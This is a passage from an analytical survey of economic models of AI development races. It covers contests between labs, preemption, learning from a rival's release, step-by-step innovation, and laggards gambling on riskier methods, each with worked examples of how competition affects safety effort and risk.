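| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger needs three times as much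 danger to offset any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Neither cause alone would lead labs to spend half their computing power on research.

The scenario's 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to produce that result. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest would have to be for labs to go this fast, but not to establish that competition makes them do so. The results also depend on the level of risk. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality matters more. If the risk is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no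 value of κ makes labs settle on spending half.

The common rule is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research for years. It works in the model because safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate while the labs wait. If that knowledge stopped growing, slowing down would only prolong the danger. If the rule can delay AI by at most twelve months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent risk.

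One lab acting alone can reduce the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that such a rule would set, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three labs. With Gan's numbers, rivals don't respond to a small cut, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond by speeding up. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to doing so. Whether rivals follow one lab in slowing down seems to depend on details of the prize that are hard to observe.

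Larger safety budgets reduce risk, but racing labs undo part of the benefit. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety budgets and a common rule on research, the risk is 4.1 percent. The model therefore predicts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

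The number of labs matters here too, although each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Two labs spend 11 percent on research and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five labs spend the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. Gan calculates these figures by assuming that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds danger of its own, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

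Gan also describes a case in which labs are always level and do not race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a lab's odds of winning. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so it has to count all of the danger it adds. The labs then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. Real open-source releases come late and leave things out, so they would only partly have this effect. But the case suggests that evenly matched labs race because they have a chance of breaking the tie.

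### When waiting offers no protection

In Gan's model, greater danger gives a lab some reason to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it gives none. Two identical players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *q* the probability that it is safe and *D* the damage that each player suffers if it is not. The payoffs are

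First to deploy: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − *q*)*D*

The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*q*, however large *D* is. But deploying is worth more than zero only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect to lose.

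Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is 50 percent likely to be safe, and the damage to each player is 100. Players deploy once AGI is worth 20, but they don't break even until it is worth 120. If AGI is worth 60, the first to deploy expects a payoff of −30 and the second expects −50, so each wants to be first. Doubling the damage to 200 raises the break-even point to 220, but players still deploy at 20. Greater damage therefore widens the suicide region, the range of values at which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

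Players who consider themselves more careful than their rivals hurry even more. If each believes that its own AGI is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 40 percent, then going first also seems to prevent an expected damage of 10. In the first example this offsets the entire cost of deployment, so both players would deploy AGI at any value above zero.

The damage cancels because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If one player's restraint led the other to wait too, not deploying would be worth zero instead of −50, and the damage would count in full. Tan contrasts this model with one from RAND, a research organisation, in which two identical players choose before the race starts whether to speed up. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable if the damage exceeds the advantage of going first. Identical firms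 also stop in time in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where each sees the other stop. The suicide region is therefore a risk mainly for rivals who expect no response to their restraint.

Giving the second player part of the prize, as a windfall clause might, also makes waiting more attractive. A planner who counted the damage to both players would deploy at a value of 220 in the first example. By Tan's formula, the players would wait that long only if the second player received about 45 percent of the prize.

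### When firms wait to learn from a rival

A firm has more reason to wait if it can avoid the harm from a rival's mistake. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two identical firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe system harms society, but of the two firms, only the one that released it pays, through legal liability. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. If both systems are safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

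Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs its owner 940, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe. A firm that releases now expects to earn 90 − 94 = −4 in the first period. Suppose also that private tests are perfect and that the two firms' systems share the same flaws, so both are safe or neither is. If both firms tested first, each would earn 45 instead of 43. Whether they test first depends on how much of the market the first firm to release keeps.

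- At 55 percent, going first is worth an extra 4.5 later, more than the 4 it costs. Both firms release now, whatever they expect the other to do.
- At 53 percent, it is worth 2.7. A firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But if both release, they share the market and the early loss, so releasing costs each only 2. A firm that expects its rival to release will therefore do the same.
- At 52 percent, it is worth 1.8, and both firms wait.

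Choi and colleagues call the middle case a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer to wait, but each releases because it expects the other to. In this example, a very small first-mover advantage is enough to cause a race, because the early loss is small too.

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose there is a 13 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, private tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected payoffs, with firm A's listed first.

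| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 25.9, 25.9 | 17.0, 34.8 |
| **A waits** | 34.8, 17.0 | 21.5, 21.5 |

The firms would earn the most in total if at least one of them released now, since that would show whether both systems are safe. But each prefers the other to go first, because the firm that waits learns the answer without risking liability. So both wait, and together they earn 43 instead of 51.8.

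Choi and colleagues find that a larger first-mover advantage generally makes a race more likely. As danger increases, racing first gives way to excessive waiting. Beyond a certain level of danger, no firm releases early, which is also what the firms would choose if they decided together. In Tan's model, by contrast, danger has no effect on timing, because a player who waits suffers just as much from a catastrophe the other causes. Similarity between the firms' systems has opposing effects. It makes a rival's release more informative, but it also makes it more likely that both firms will have safe systems to sell, which increases the value of being first.

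Waiting to learn from a failure makes sense only if the first failure is survivable and the firm can withdraw the system. These conditions may hold when a chatbot gives harmful advice or an AI agent deletes a customer's files, but not in Gan's and Tan's models, where a catastrophe is permanent and would leave nobody to learn from it.

### What identical rivals cannot show

All these models start with no gap between the competitors. They give good reasons to expect equal rivals to go faster than they would jointly prefer, at least when being first is valuable and the danger is shared. They do not show that unequal rivals would go slower. Showing that would require solving the same race with different gaps, and Gan lists observable leads among the things that could change the results.

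As a rough check, Gan's contest formula implies that when three labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent by improving its odds of winning the prize. For a lab already a year ahead of two level rivals, the gain is about 2.1 percent. The lead reduces the temptation to speed up by only about a sixth because the leader, with a 55 percent chance of winning, still has a lot to gain. The reduction could be much larger with a different prize, or if a year's lead nearly decided the contest. The calculation ignores how the rivals would respond.

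Tan expects a lead to matter more. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from being able to deploy AGI, the leader could stop worrying about being second and deploy only when the expected benefits exceeded the risks. But the laggard could use the same monitoring to see when the leader was about to deploy, and might then rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan argues for both predictions in words rather than deriving them from the equations, in which the two players are always equally close to AGI.

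## Step-by-step innovation and the escape-competition effect

Models of step-by-step innovation follow two rival firms as one moves a step ahead and the other catches up. They show how a firm's research effort depends on whether it is ahead, level or behind. The models describe ordinary industries, where firms choose only how much research to do. They include no safety variable and no disasters, but safety can be added to them.

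### Catching up before overtaking

In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) describe an economy in which two firms compete in each industry. A successful research project moves a firm one step forward and lowers its costs by a fixed proportion. A laggard must draw level with the leader before it can move ahead, so the two firms are always neck and neck for a while before the lead changes hands.

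In most earlier growth models, an outsider leapfrogs the incumbent. The outsider starts with no profit, so its reward for innovating is the entire profit it makes as the new leader. Competition lowers that profit and therefore discourages research. In a step-by-step model, the innovator already earns a profit in the market, so its reward is the increase in that profit. Competition can make this increase larger by reducing the profits of level firms more than the leader's, which is called the escape-competition effect. Suppose level firms earn 40 each and a leader earns 100, so moving ahead is worth 60. If fiercer competition cuts these profits to 10 and 90, moving ahead is worth 80.

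Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that when a laggard cannot leapfrog, a rival's tiny head start can be enough to drive it out of the race. When research has several stages, leapfrogging becomes possible and competition continues. The laggard in a step-by-step model can't leapfrog either, but it keeps competing because there is no final prize to lose and drawing level gives it a new chance to lead. Aghion, Harris and colleagues say their results would still hold if a successful laggard could leapfrog into a slight lead.

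### Why laggards lose heart

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, study a race with many stages and a final winner. In their main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap closes. In a second, two-dimensional model, these results hold only under certain conditions.

An example in Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) shows where this pattern comes from. Two firms compete for a prize of 1 through a series of contests, and a firm's chance of winning each contest is its share of the total effort. If both need one more win, each puts in 0.25 of effort and expects a net gain of 0.25, half the prize minus its effort.

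Now suppose A needs one more win and B needs two. If A wins, it gets the whole prize. If it loses, it returns to a level race worth 0.25, so winning is worth 0.75 more to A than losing. B gets 0.25 if it wins and nothing if it loses. With these stakes, in the standard solution A spends 0.14 and B spends 0.05. B is discouraged because a win would only return it to a level race that takes a lot of effort. A can then reduce its effort too, and it still wins three times in four.

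The effect is stronger when luck matters less. If the firm with the higher effort always wins, two level firms compete so hard that neither expects any net gain. Catching up is then worth nothing to B, so it gives up as soon as it falls behind.

Konrad also describes an exception to the rule that close rivals fight hardest. In a tug-of-war where losing hurts more than winning helps, two level players may stay level indefinitely, with neither making any effort, because a player close to defeat would fight so hard that pushing it there isn't worth the effort.

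Laboratory results on these predictions are mixed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found that effort was highest among tied players and lowest among followers, but *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind.

### The one-step duopoly

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) limits the gap between the two firms to one step, which makes the step-by-step model simple enough to solve by hand. If the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. The leader therefore gains nothing from research and does none.

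A leader earns a profit of π and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms each earn (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures competition. At Δ = 0.5 they collude fully, and each earns half of what a leader would. At Δ = 1 they compete on price until neither makes a profit.

Research effort *n* costs *n*²/2 and succeeds at a rate of *n* per unit of time. The laggard also catches up at a rate *h* without any effort, by copying. Let *n*₀ be the effort of each level firm and *n*₋₁ the laggard's. With a discount rate of *r*, the values of leading (*V*₁), trailing (*V*₋₁) and being level (*V*₀) satisfy

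*rV*₁ = π + (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₀ − *V*₁)

*rV*₋₁ = (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₀ − *V*₋₁) − *n*₋₁²/2

*rV*₀ = (1 − Δ)π + *n*₀(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + *n*₀(*V*₋₁ − *V*₀) − *n*₀²/2

Each line is a firm's current profit plus the gains and losses it expects from changing position, minus the cost of its research. The leader, for example, earns π but loses its lead if the laggard catches up. In the last line, the first *n*₀ is the firm's own effort and the second is its rival's, which the firm takes as given.

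A firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more, which is *n*, equals the value of a success. This gives *n*₀ = *V*₁ − *V*₀ for a level firm and *n*₋₁ = *V*₀ − *V*₋₁ for a laggard. Subtracting the third value equation from the first and substituting these expressions gives

*rn*₀ = Δπ − *hn*₀ − *n*₀²/2.

With no discounting, *r* is zero and the solution is

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*.

Subtracting the second equation from the third in the same way gives

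*rn*₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π + *n*₀²/2 − (*h* + *n*₀)*n*₋₁ − *n*₋₁²/2,

and, again with *r* at zero,

*n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2π) − *h* − *n*₀.

These are the formulas in the 2005 paper. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues also ran simulations with a positive discount rate, and all their results held.

The next table uses π = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1.

| Competition (Δ) | Effort of each level firm | Laggard's effort | Share of time spent level | Total innovation |
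|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 31% | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 24% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 |

Competition raises the effort of level firms because it lowers what they earn while level and leaves the leader's profit unchanged. It also lowers the laggard's effort, because drawing level brings less profit. The laggard still does some research at Δ = 1, when level firms earn nothing, because it has to draw level before it can lead.

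### The inverted U

Whether competition raises innovation in the whole industry depends on how often the firms are level. They stop being level when either one innovates, which happens at a rate of 2*n*₀, and they become level again at a rate of *n*₋₁ + *h*. In the long run they are therefore level for a share of the time equal to

(*n*₋₁ + *h*)/(2*n*₀ + *n*₋₁ + *h*).

Total innovation counts both kinds of change, steps ahead and catching up, and comes to 4*n*₀(*n*₋₁ + *h*)/(2*n*₀ + *n*₋₁ + *h*).

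In the table, total innovation falls with every increase in competition. If copying is easier, with *h* at 0.3, total innovation follows an inverted U, rising from 0.785 at Δ = 0.5 to a peak of 0.804 near Δ = 0.725 and then falling to 0.790 at Δ = 1. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues designed the model to explain an inverted U they had found in the patents of British firms.

At the peak, a level firm innovates exactly as fast as a laggard catches up, at a rate of 0.60 in this example. When competition is weaker, level firms are slow to break away and the industry is level much of the time, so speeding them up has a large effect. When competition is stronger, one firm is behind most of the time and has little incentive to catch up, and further competition slows it more. With π at 0.5, the curve is an inverted U only when *h* is between about 0.14 and 0.47. Competition always lowers total innovation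 when *h* is below that range and always raises it when *h* is above.

The model also predicts that competition widens the average gap between firms, because it makes level firms break away sooner and laggards catch up later. In the table, the share of time firms spend level falls from 31 to 20 percent.

Easier copying has the opposite effect. Raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 at Δ = 0.5 lowers a level firm's effort from 0.61 to 0.47, because a lead doesn't last as long, but raises the share of time the firms are level from 31 to 42 percent. If AI developers can copy each other easily, this model predicts that they will often be level but will put in less effort when they are.

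### Larger gaps

The one-step leader does no research, but only because it has nothing further to gain in that model. In Aghion, Harris and colleagues' version, the gap can grow to any size and leaders keep doing research. With parameters set to roughly match growth and research spending in the post-war United States, level firms in this version do more research than leaders. But if each step is very small and competition is less than perfect, a leader does almost as much research as a level firm, because one more step adds nearly as much to its profit. A lead therefore reduces research only if each further step adds less to the leader's profit than the one before.

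In the same version with small steps, a laggard works harder the further behind it is, because a single success takes it to the frontier however large the gap. A firm five steps behind therefore has about five times as much to gain as a firm one step behind. In Harris and Vickers' race, by contrast, effort falls as the gap widens. When Aghion, Harris and colleagues made it harder to catch up from further back, laggards did less research, while leaders and level firms did more because a lead was easier to keep.

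In AI, the discouragement effect is much more likely when a laggard has to repeat each stage of the leader's work than when it can reach the frontier with one good idea or a copied method.

### When faster research crowds out safety

No published step-by-step model appears to include AI safety. One could add it by assuming that research and safety compete for the same people, computing power or time, so that a firm working harder on research is less safe.

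Under this assumption, neck-and-neck firms are the most dangerous. In the table's first row, two level firms together put 1.23 into research, while a leader and a laggard together put in 0.46, all of it from the laggard. A firm comfortably ahead has resources to spare for safety. The step-by-step model therefore also predicts, as the one-shot contests do, that a lead makes a developer safer, but for a different reason. In a one-shot contest the leader can slow down and still win, whereas here it has little to gain from going faster.

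More competition doesn't necessarily make the industry more dangerous overall. Suppose either firm can cause a disaster, and the danger from each is proportional to its research effort. Raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 then lowers the average danger by about 9 percent. Level firms put in almost 50 percent more effort, but they are level less often, and laggards do less research. If danger instead grows with the square of effort, the same change raises the average danger by about 10 percent, because the bursts of fast research while the firms are level outweigh the slower periods in between.

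In Gan's model, where each lab's safety share is fixed, moving faster reduces safety because the lab loses research time, not computing power. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and a lab that reaches a given level a year earlier misses that reduction. If safety knowledge accumulates this way, a firm can become less safe by speeding up even if it never cuts its safety budget.

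These calculations take each firm's effort from a model without disasters. A firm that expected to suffer from a disaster would have a reason to do less research, which can reverse the pattern for level firms. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which level firms both pause as long as their capability is not too far above what is safe.

### When customers or regulators reward safety

If buyers prefer the safer of two products, a firm can also escape competition by making its product safer. In that case, the most intense rivalry produces the most safety work.

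The closest existing model is about pollution. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) study pairs of firms that start each period level. One firm in each pair has a chance to develop a cleaner product. If it succeeds, the product pollutes less by a factor of γ, and the firm earns the leader's profit for that period. Customers' concern about their own pollution is δ, and they will pay up to γ^δ times as much for the cleaner product. This makes the leader's profit 1 − γ^(−δ), as a share of what customers spend. Level firms again earn a fraction 1 − Δ of it each. If trying with probability of success *z* costs κ*z*²/2, the firm's best choice is

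*z* = Δ(1 − γ^(−δ))/κ.

The table shows the probability of a clean innovation when each one halves pollution (γ = 2) and κ is 1.

| Customers' concern (δ) | Moderate competition (Δ = 0.5) | Full competition (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 29% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |

Competition has no effect if customers don't care, and its effect grows as they care more. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues report the same interaction in car industry patents. If δ stands for concern about safety, AI developers that are level with each other would invest heavily in safety, and one with a comfortable lead would invest less. The leader would still have the safer product but less reason to improve it.

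Competition can increase total pollution even when it makes products cleaner, because it also lowers prices and people buy more. In the table's bottom row, full competition doubles the chance of a clean innovation, but by the model's formulas total pollution still rises by 43 percent. If κ is 0.55 instead of 1, clean innovation is common enough that pollution falls by 18 percent. Competition between AI developers could similarly make each use of a system safer but increase the total risk because people use it more.

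A regulator, rather than customers, could reward safety by letting firms sell only systems that pass a safety test. A firm that passes alone has the market to itself, so level firms have a strong reason to invest until they pass. Once both have passed, the test gives neither a reason to do more, unless the regulator raises the standard or favours the safer system in some other way, for example when the government buys AI services.

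### What decides between the two

Both effects can operate at once, and a small extension of the pollution model shows when each is stronger. Suppose a level firm chooses its capability effort *a* and its safety effort *s*. Success brings an extra profit of Δπ_c in capability or Δπ_s in safety. The firm also values each unit of safety effort at *b* for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as liability or its own fear of a disaster. The efforts cost

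*a*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *kas*,

where *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one gets in the way of work on the other. Setting the marginal cost of each effort equal to its marginal benefit gives

*a* + *ks* = Δπ_c and *s* + *ka* = *b* + Δπ_s.

Solving for safety effort gives

*s* = (*b* + Δ(π_s − *k*π_c))/(1 − *k*²),

as long as neither effort would be negative. Competition therefore raises safety effort if π_s is greater than *k*π_c and lowers it otherwise. A comfortable leader, with no further step to gain in either direction, does no capability research and sets its safety effort at *b*.

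With *b* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5 and π_c = 0.4, the safety efforts are as follows.

| Reward for being safer (π_s) | Level firm, Δ = 0.5 | Level firm, Δ = 1 | Comfortable leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that the same lead can come with either more or less safety effort. The leader puts more effort into safety than level rivals would if the market doesn't reward safety, and less if the market rewards it well. The leader is more likely to make the greater effort when *k* is higher, meaning that capability and safety compete more directly for resources.

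*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, states a similar condition in words. It argues that fierce competition can lead to too much or too little safety research, depending on how well safety research pays compared with other research. It predicts that competition will encourage safety against many kinds of accident, partly because safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality, but it finds that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks.

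This suggests that the answer differs by type of safety. Customers notice when a coding agent deletes their files, and they can switch to a rival's product, so π_s is fairly high for that kind of safety. They can't easily tell which of two systems is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Even if they could, a customer who paid more for the safer system would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Drivers who buy cleaner cars also get little of the benefit, and in the pollution model they buy them out of guilt or embarrassment about their own emissions. An AI customer may not feel responsible in the same way for a developer's training methods. Close competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while drawing effort away from preventing catastrophes.

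The reward also depends on whether a firm can keep its safety advantage. If rivals immediately copy a new safety method, the firm that developed it gains no lead and has less reason to invest, just as a high *h* lowers the effort of level firms in the one-step model. Secrecy would restore the incentive but leave the laggard's system less safe, which matters a great deal if any developer can cause the disaster. Public funding for safety research avoids this trade-off because it doesn't rely on a firm profiting from being safer than its rivals.

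## When a developer that is behind gambles

A developer that is discouraged by being behind does less research, as the step-by-step models predict. It may still become more dangerous, because it can choose riskier methods even while doing less research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a 1987 model of two firms and two stages of innovation, predicts that the leader invests more than the follower and that the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that require the same effort on average. Similarly, an AI lab with a small budget could spend all of it on an untested training method.

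Economists who study this choice usually use "risk" to mean unpredictable progress. A research project that will either succeed brilliantly or fail completely is risky in this sense even if it endangers nobody. This kind of risk matters for safety when the less predictable option is also the more dangerous one, for example because it means releasing a system before anyone has tested it properly.

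### Why being behind makes a gamble attractive

Suppose a firm's position is worth 85 if it is two steps ahead, 80 if it is one step ahead, 50 if it is level, 20 if it is one step behind and 15 if it is two steps behind. Now suppose a fair coin toss would move the gap by one step in either direction. A firm one step ahead would end up with 85 or 50, an average of 67.5, so it would rather keep the 80 it has. A firm one step behind would end up with 50 or 15, an average of 32.5, so it would prefer the toss to keeping its 20.

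Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows how this pattern can arise when research budgets are fixed and firms choose only what to work on. Two firms each pick one of two research paths. The gap between them stays the same if they pick the same path, because they succeed or fail together, but it can change if they pick different paths, because one may succeed while the other fails. The leader therefore tries to copy the laggard, and the laggard tries to be different, much as the leading boat in a two-boat sailing race copies the course of the boat behind.

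If one path is slightly more promising, the leader takes it more often than the laggard does. When the laggard takes the worse path, it gives up some expected progress for a better chance of closing the gap, and on average it falls further behind. If one path is much better, both firms take it. Cabral proves the result for large leads, and for smaller leads only under further conditions.

Firms may also be able to choose directly between steady and erratic progress. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the steady method and the laggard the erratic one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) studies a version in which the firms' choices affect how much the gap fluctuates but not its average movement. Each firm's profit rises with its position but has an upper and a lower limit, so a firm far ahead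 has little left to gain and a firm far behind has little left to lose. Firms that are patient enough play safe when sufficiently far ahead and take risks when sufficiently far behind.

Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both firms take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

How much risk the leader takes also depends on the number of rivals. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) prove that in the final period of a two-player contest, the leader takes as little risk as possible and the follower as much as possible, provided that outcomes are symmetric and extreme results are less likely than moderate ones. With three or more players, the followers still take as much risk as they can, but the leader plays safe only if its lead is large enough.

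Suppose a leader has a negligible lead over two rivals that are both gambling. It wins one time in four if it stands still, because both gambles must turn out worse than average, and one time in three if it gambles too. If its lead over both rivals equals one standard deviation of a gamble, it wins 71 percent of the time by standing still and 63 percent by gambling. An AI developer with a narrow lead over several rivals may therefore have the same reason to take risks as they do.

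Other assumptions can also change the leader's choice. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka find that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the outcomes of the two players' gambles are correlated. Chen and colleagues mention a two-fund model by Taylor that predicts, contrary to the usual pattern, that the better-performing fund takes more risk.

### A last round with a possible disaster

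None of these models includes a disaster. The last round of a race between two players shows what adding one changes. As in the one-shot contests, each player values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity, *e*.

Playing safe adds 1 to a player's score, and the rival plays safe. Gambling adds 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise adds nothing, so it also adds 1 on average. But gambling carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that harms both players.

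A player who is 2 behind and plays safe is certain to lose, and gets 1 − *e*. If it gambles and avoids a disaster, it wins one time in four. Its expected payoff is

0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − *e*)) = 0.9 − 0.675*e*.

This is more than 1 − *e* when *e* is above 0.1/0.325, or about 0.31.

A level player who plays safe wins half the time and gets 1 − 0.5*e*. Gambling would get it 0.9 − 0.675*e*, which is less at any level of enmity, because the gamble halves its chance of winning and adds danger. A player who is 10 behind loses whether or not it gambles, so it has no reason to accept the danger.

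| Points behind | Chance of winning by playing safe | Chance of winning by gambling, if there is no disaster | Gambles if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | never gambles |
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 25% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | never gambles |

The rival does better to play safe, even when the developer behind it gambles. If a rival that is 2 ahead gambled too, its chance of being overtaken would fall from 4 in 16 to 3 in 16. But the second gamble would add its own 10 percent chance of disaster, which outweighs that benefit.

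At enmity 1, a player that is 2 behind gambles even if disaster is almost certain, because it considers losing as bad as disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a milder version of this attitude, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises contestants in a weak position to make their results as variable as possible, but finds that moderate variability is sometimes better. An AI developer that is slightly behind might therefore gamble by skipping one round of testing, while one further behind would have to skip them all.

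### When a laggard gives up

In a longer race, a developer that is behind can also drop out. Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models two competitors that pay a running cost to stay in a race for a single prize. The leader has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. Each competitor can progress steadily or use a risky method whose results vary.

The follower uses the risky method for as long as it stays in the race, however poor that method is on average. If it used the safe method, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the follower would be spending money on a race it would lose. Once the gap is large enough, even the risky method gives the follower too small a chance of winning, and it drops out.

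How far behind a follower must be before it drops out depends on the value of the prize. Suppose the leader needs two years on average to finish, the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, and the progress from a year of using the risky method has a standard deviation equal to one year of safe progress. By Liu's equations with no discounting, a follower gives up when it is about 1.0 years behind if the prize is worth five years of its costs, and about 2.3 years behind if the prize is worth twenty. A very valuable prize, such as leadership in AI, could therefore keep developers gambling even when they are far behind.

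The leader's behaviour depends on how the risky method compares with the safe one. If the risky method is no better on average, the leader never uses it while ahead. If it is much better, both competitors always use it. If it is only somewhat better, the leader uses it when its lead is large, because a little more progress would drive the follower out for good.

Liu assumes that a competitor cannot return after leaving, which may be too strong an assumption for AI companies. A company could stop training frontier models and start again after a rival published a useful method.

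### Choosing when to deploy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing to deploy a new technology, and it again includes the possibility of disaster. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, whatever its rival does. Both states can see each other's level.

In each period, both states decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy, and which version of the technology to deploy. A state cannot deploy a version above its knowledge level. A more capable version gives it a better chance of winning. The danger depends on how far the version is below the state's knowledge level. A state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge faces what Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call the full implementation risk, and a state that deploys one level below its limit faces a smaller, partial risk. At level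 3, the technology always works and never causes a disaster.

If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version makes the first attempt, and a coin toss decides who goes first if the versions are equal. Each attempt leads to victory, a shared disaster or nothing. If no attempt is decisive, the race continues to the next period. The payoffs are equivalent to those in the one-shot contests, with enmity below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

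A state that waits has time to learn how to deploy the same version more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The leader can use a powerful version or a basic one, while the laggard can use only the basic one and understands it less well than the leader does. The next table gives the chances for a single attempt.

| Attempt | Victory | Disaster | Nothing |
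|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, basic version | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Leader, basic version | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| Leader, powerful version | 45% | 20% | 35% |

Suppose also that knowledge grows so slowly that somebody almost always ends the race before either state learns more. If the laggard waits, the leader uses the basic version until the race ends, with a 95 percent chance of victory and a 5 percent chance of disaster. At enmity 0.6, the leader's victory is worth 0.4 to the laggard, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If the laggard deploys and ends the race itself, it has a 50 percent chance of victory and a 50 percent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.5. The laggard therefore deploys.

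At enmity 0.3, the laggard values the leader's victory at 0.7. Letting the leader end the race is then worth 0.67 to the laggard, so it waits. With the other numbers unchanged, it would deploy only if enmity were above about 0.47.

### How the leader reacts

The laggard's decision can make the leader less careful too. At enmity 0.6, a race that the laggard ends is worth only 0.2 to the leader. If the leader keeps using the basic version, each state ends the race half the time, and the leader's expected payoff is (0.95 + 0.2)/2, or about 0.58. If it switches to the powerful version, it always makes the first attempt and ends 82 percent of races. The powerful version causes a disaster in 31 percent of the races it ends, but the leader's expected payoff still rises to about 0.61.

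So the leader accepts more danger from its own technology to give the laggard fewer chances to cause a disaster or win. If the laggard waited, the leader would use the basic version and expect a payoff of 0.95.

Solving the example for other levels of enmity gives the following results. The last column shows the risk if the laggard has caught up and both states are at level 2.

| Enmity | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Total risk with a gap | Total risk when level |
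|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Basic version | Waits | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | Powerful version | Basic version | 34% | 5% |
| 0.8 | Powerful version | Basic version | 34% | 31% |

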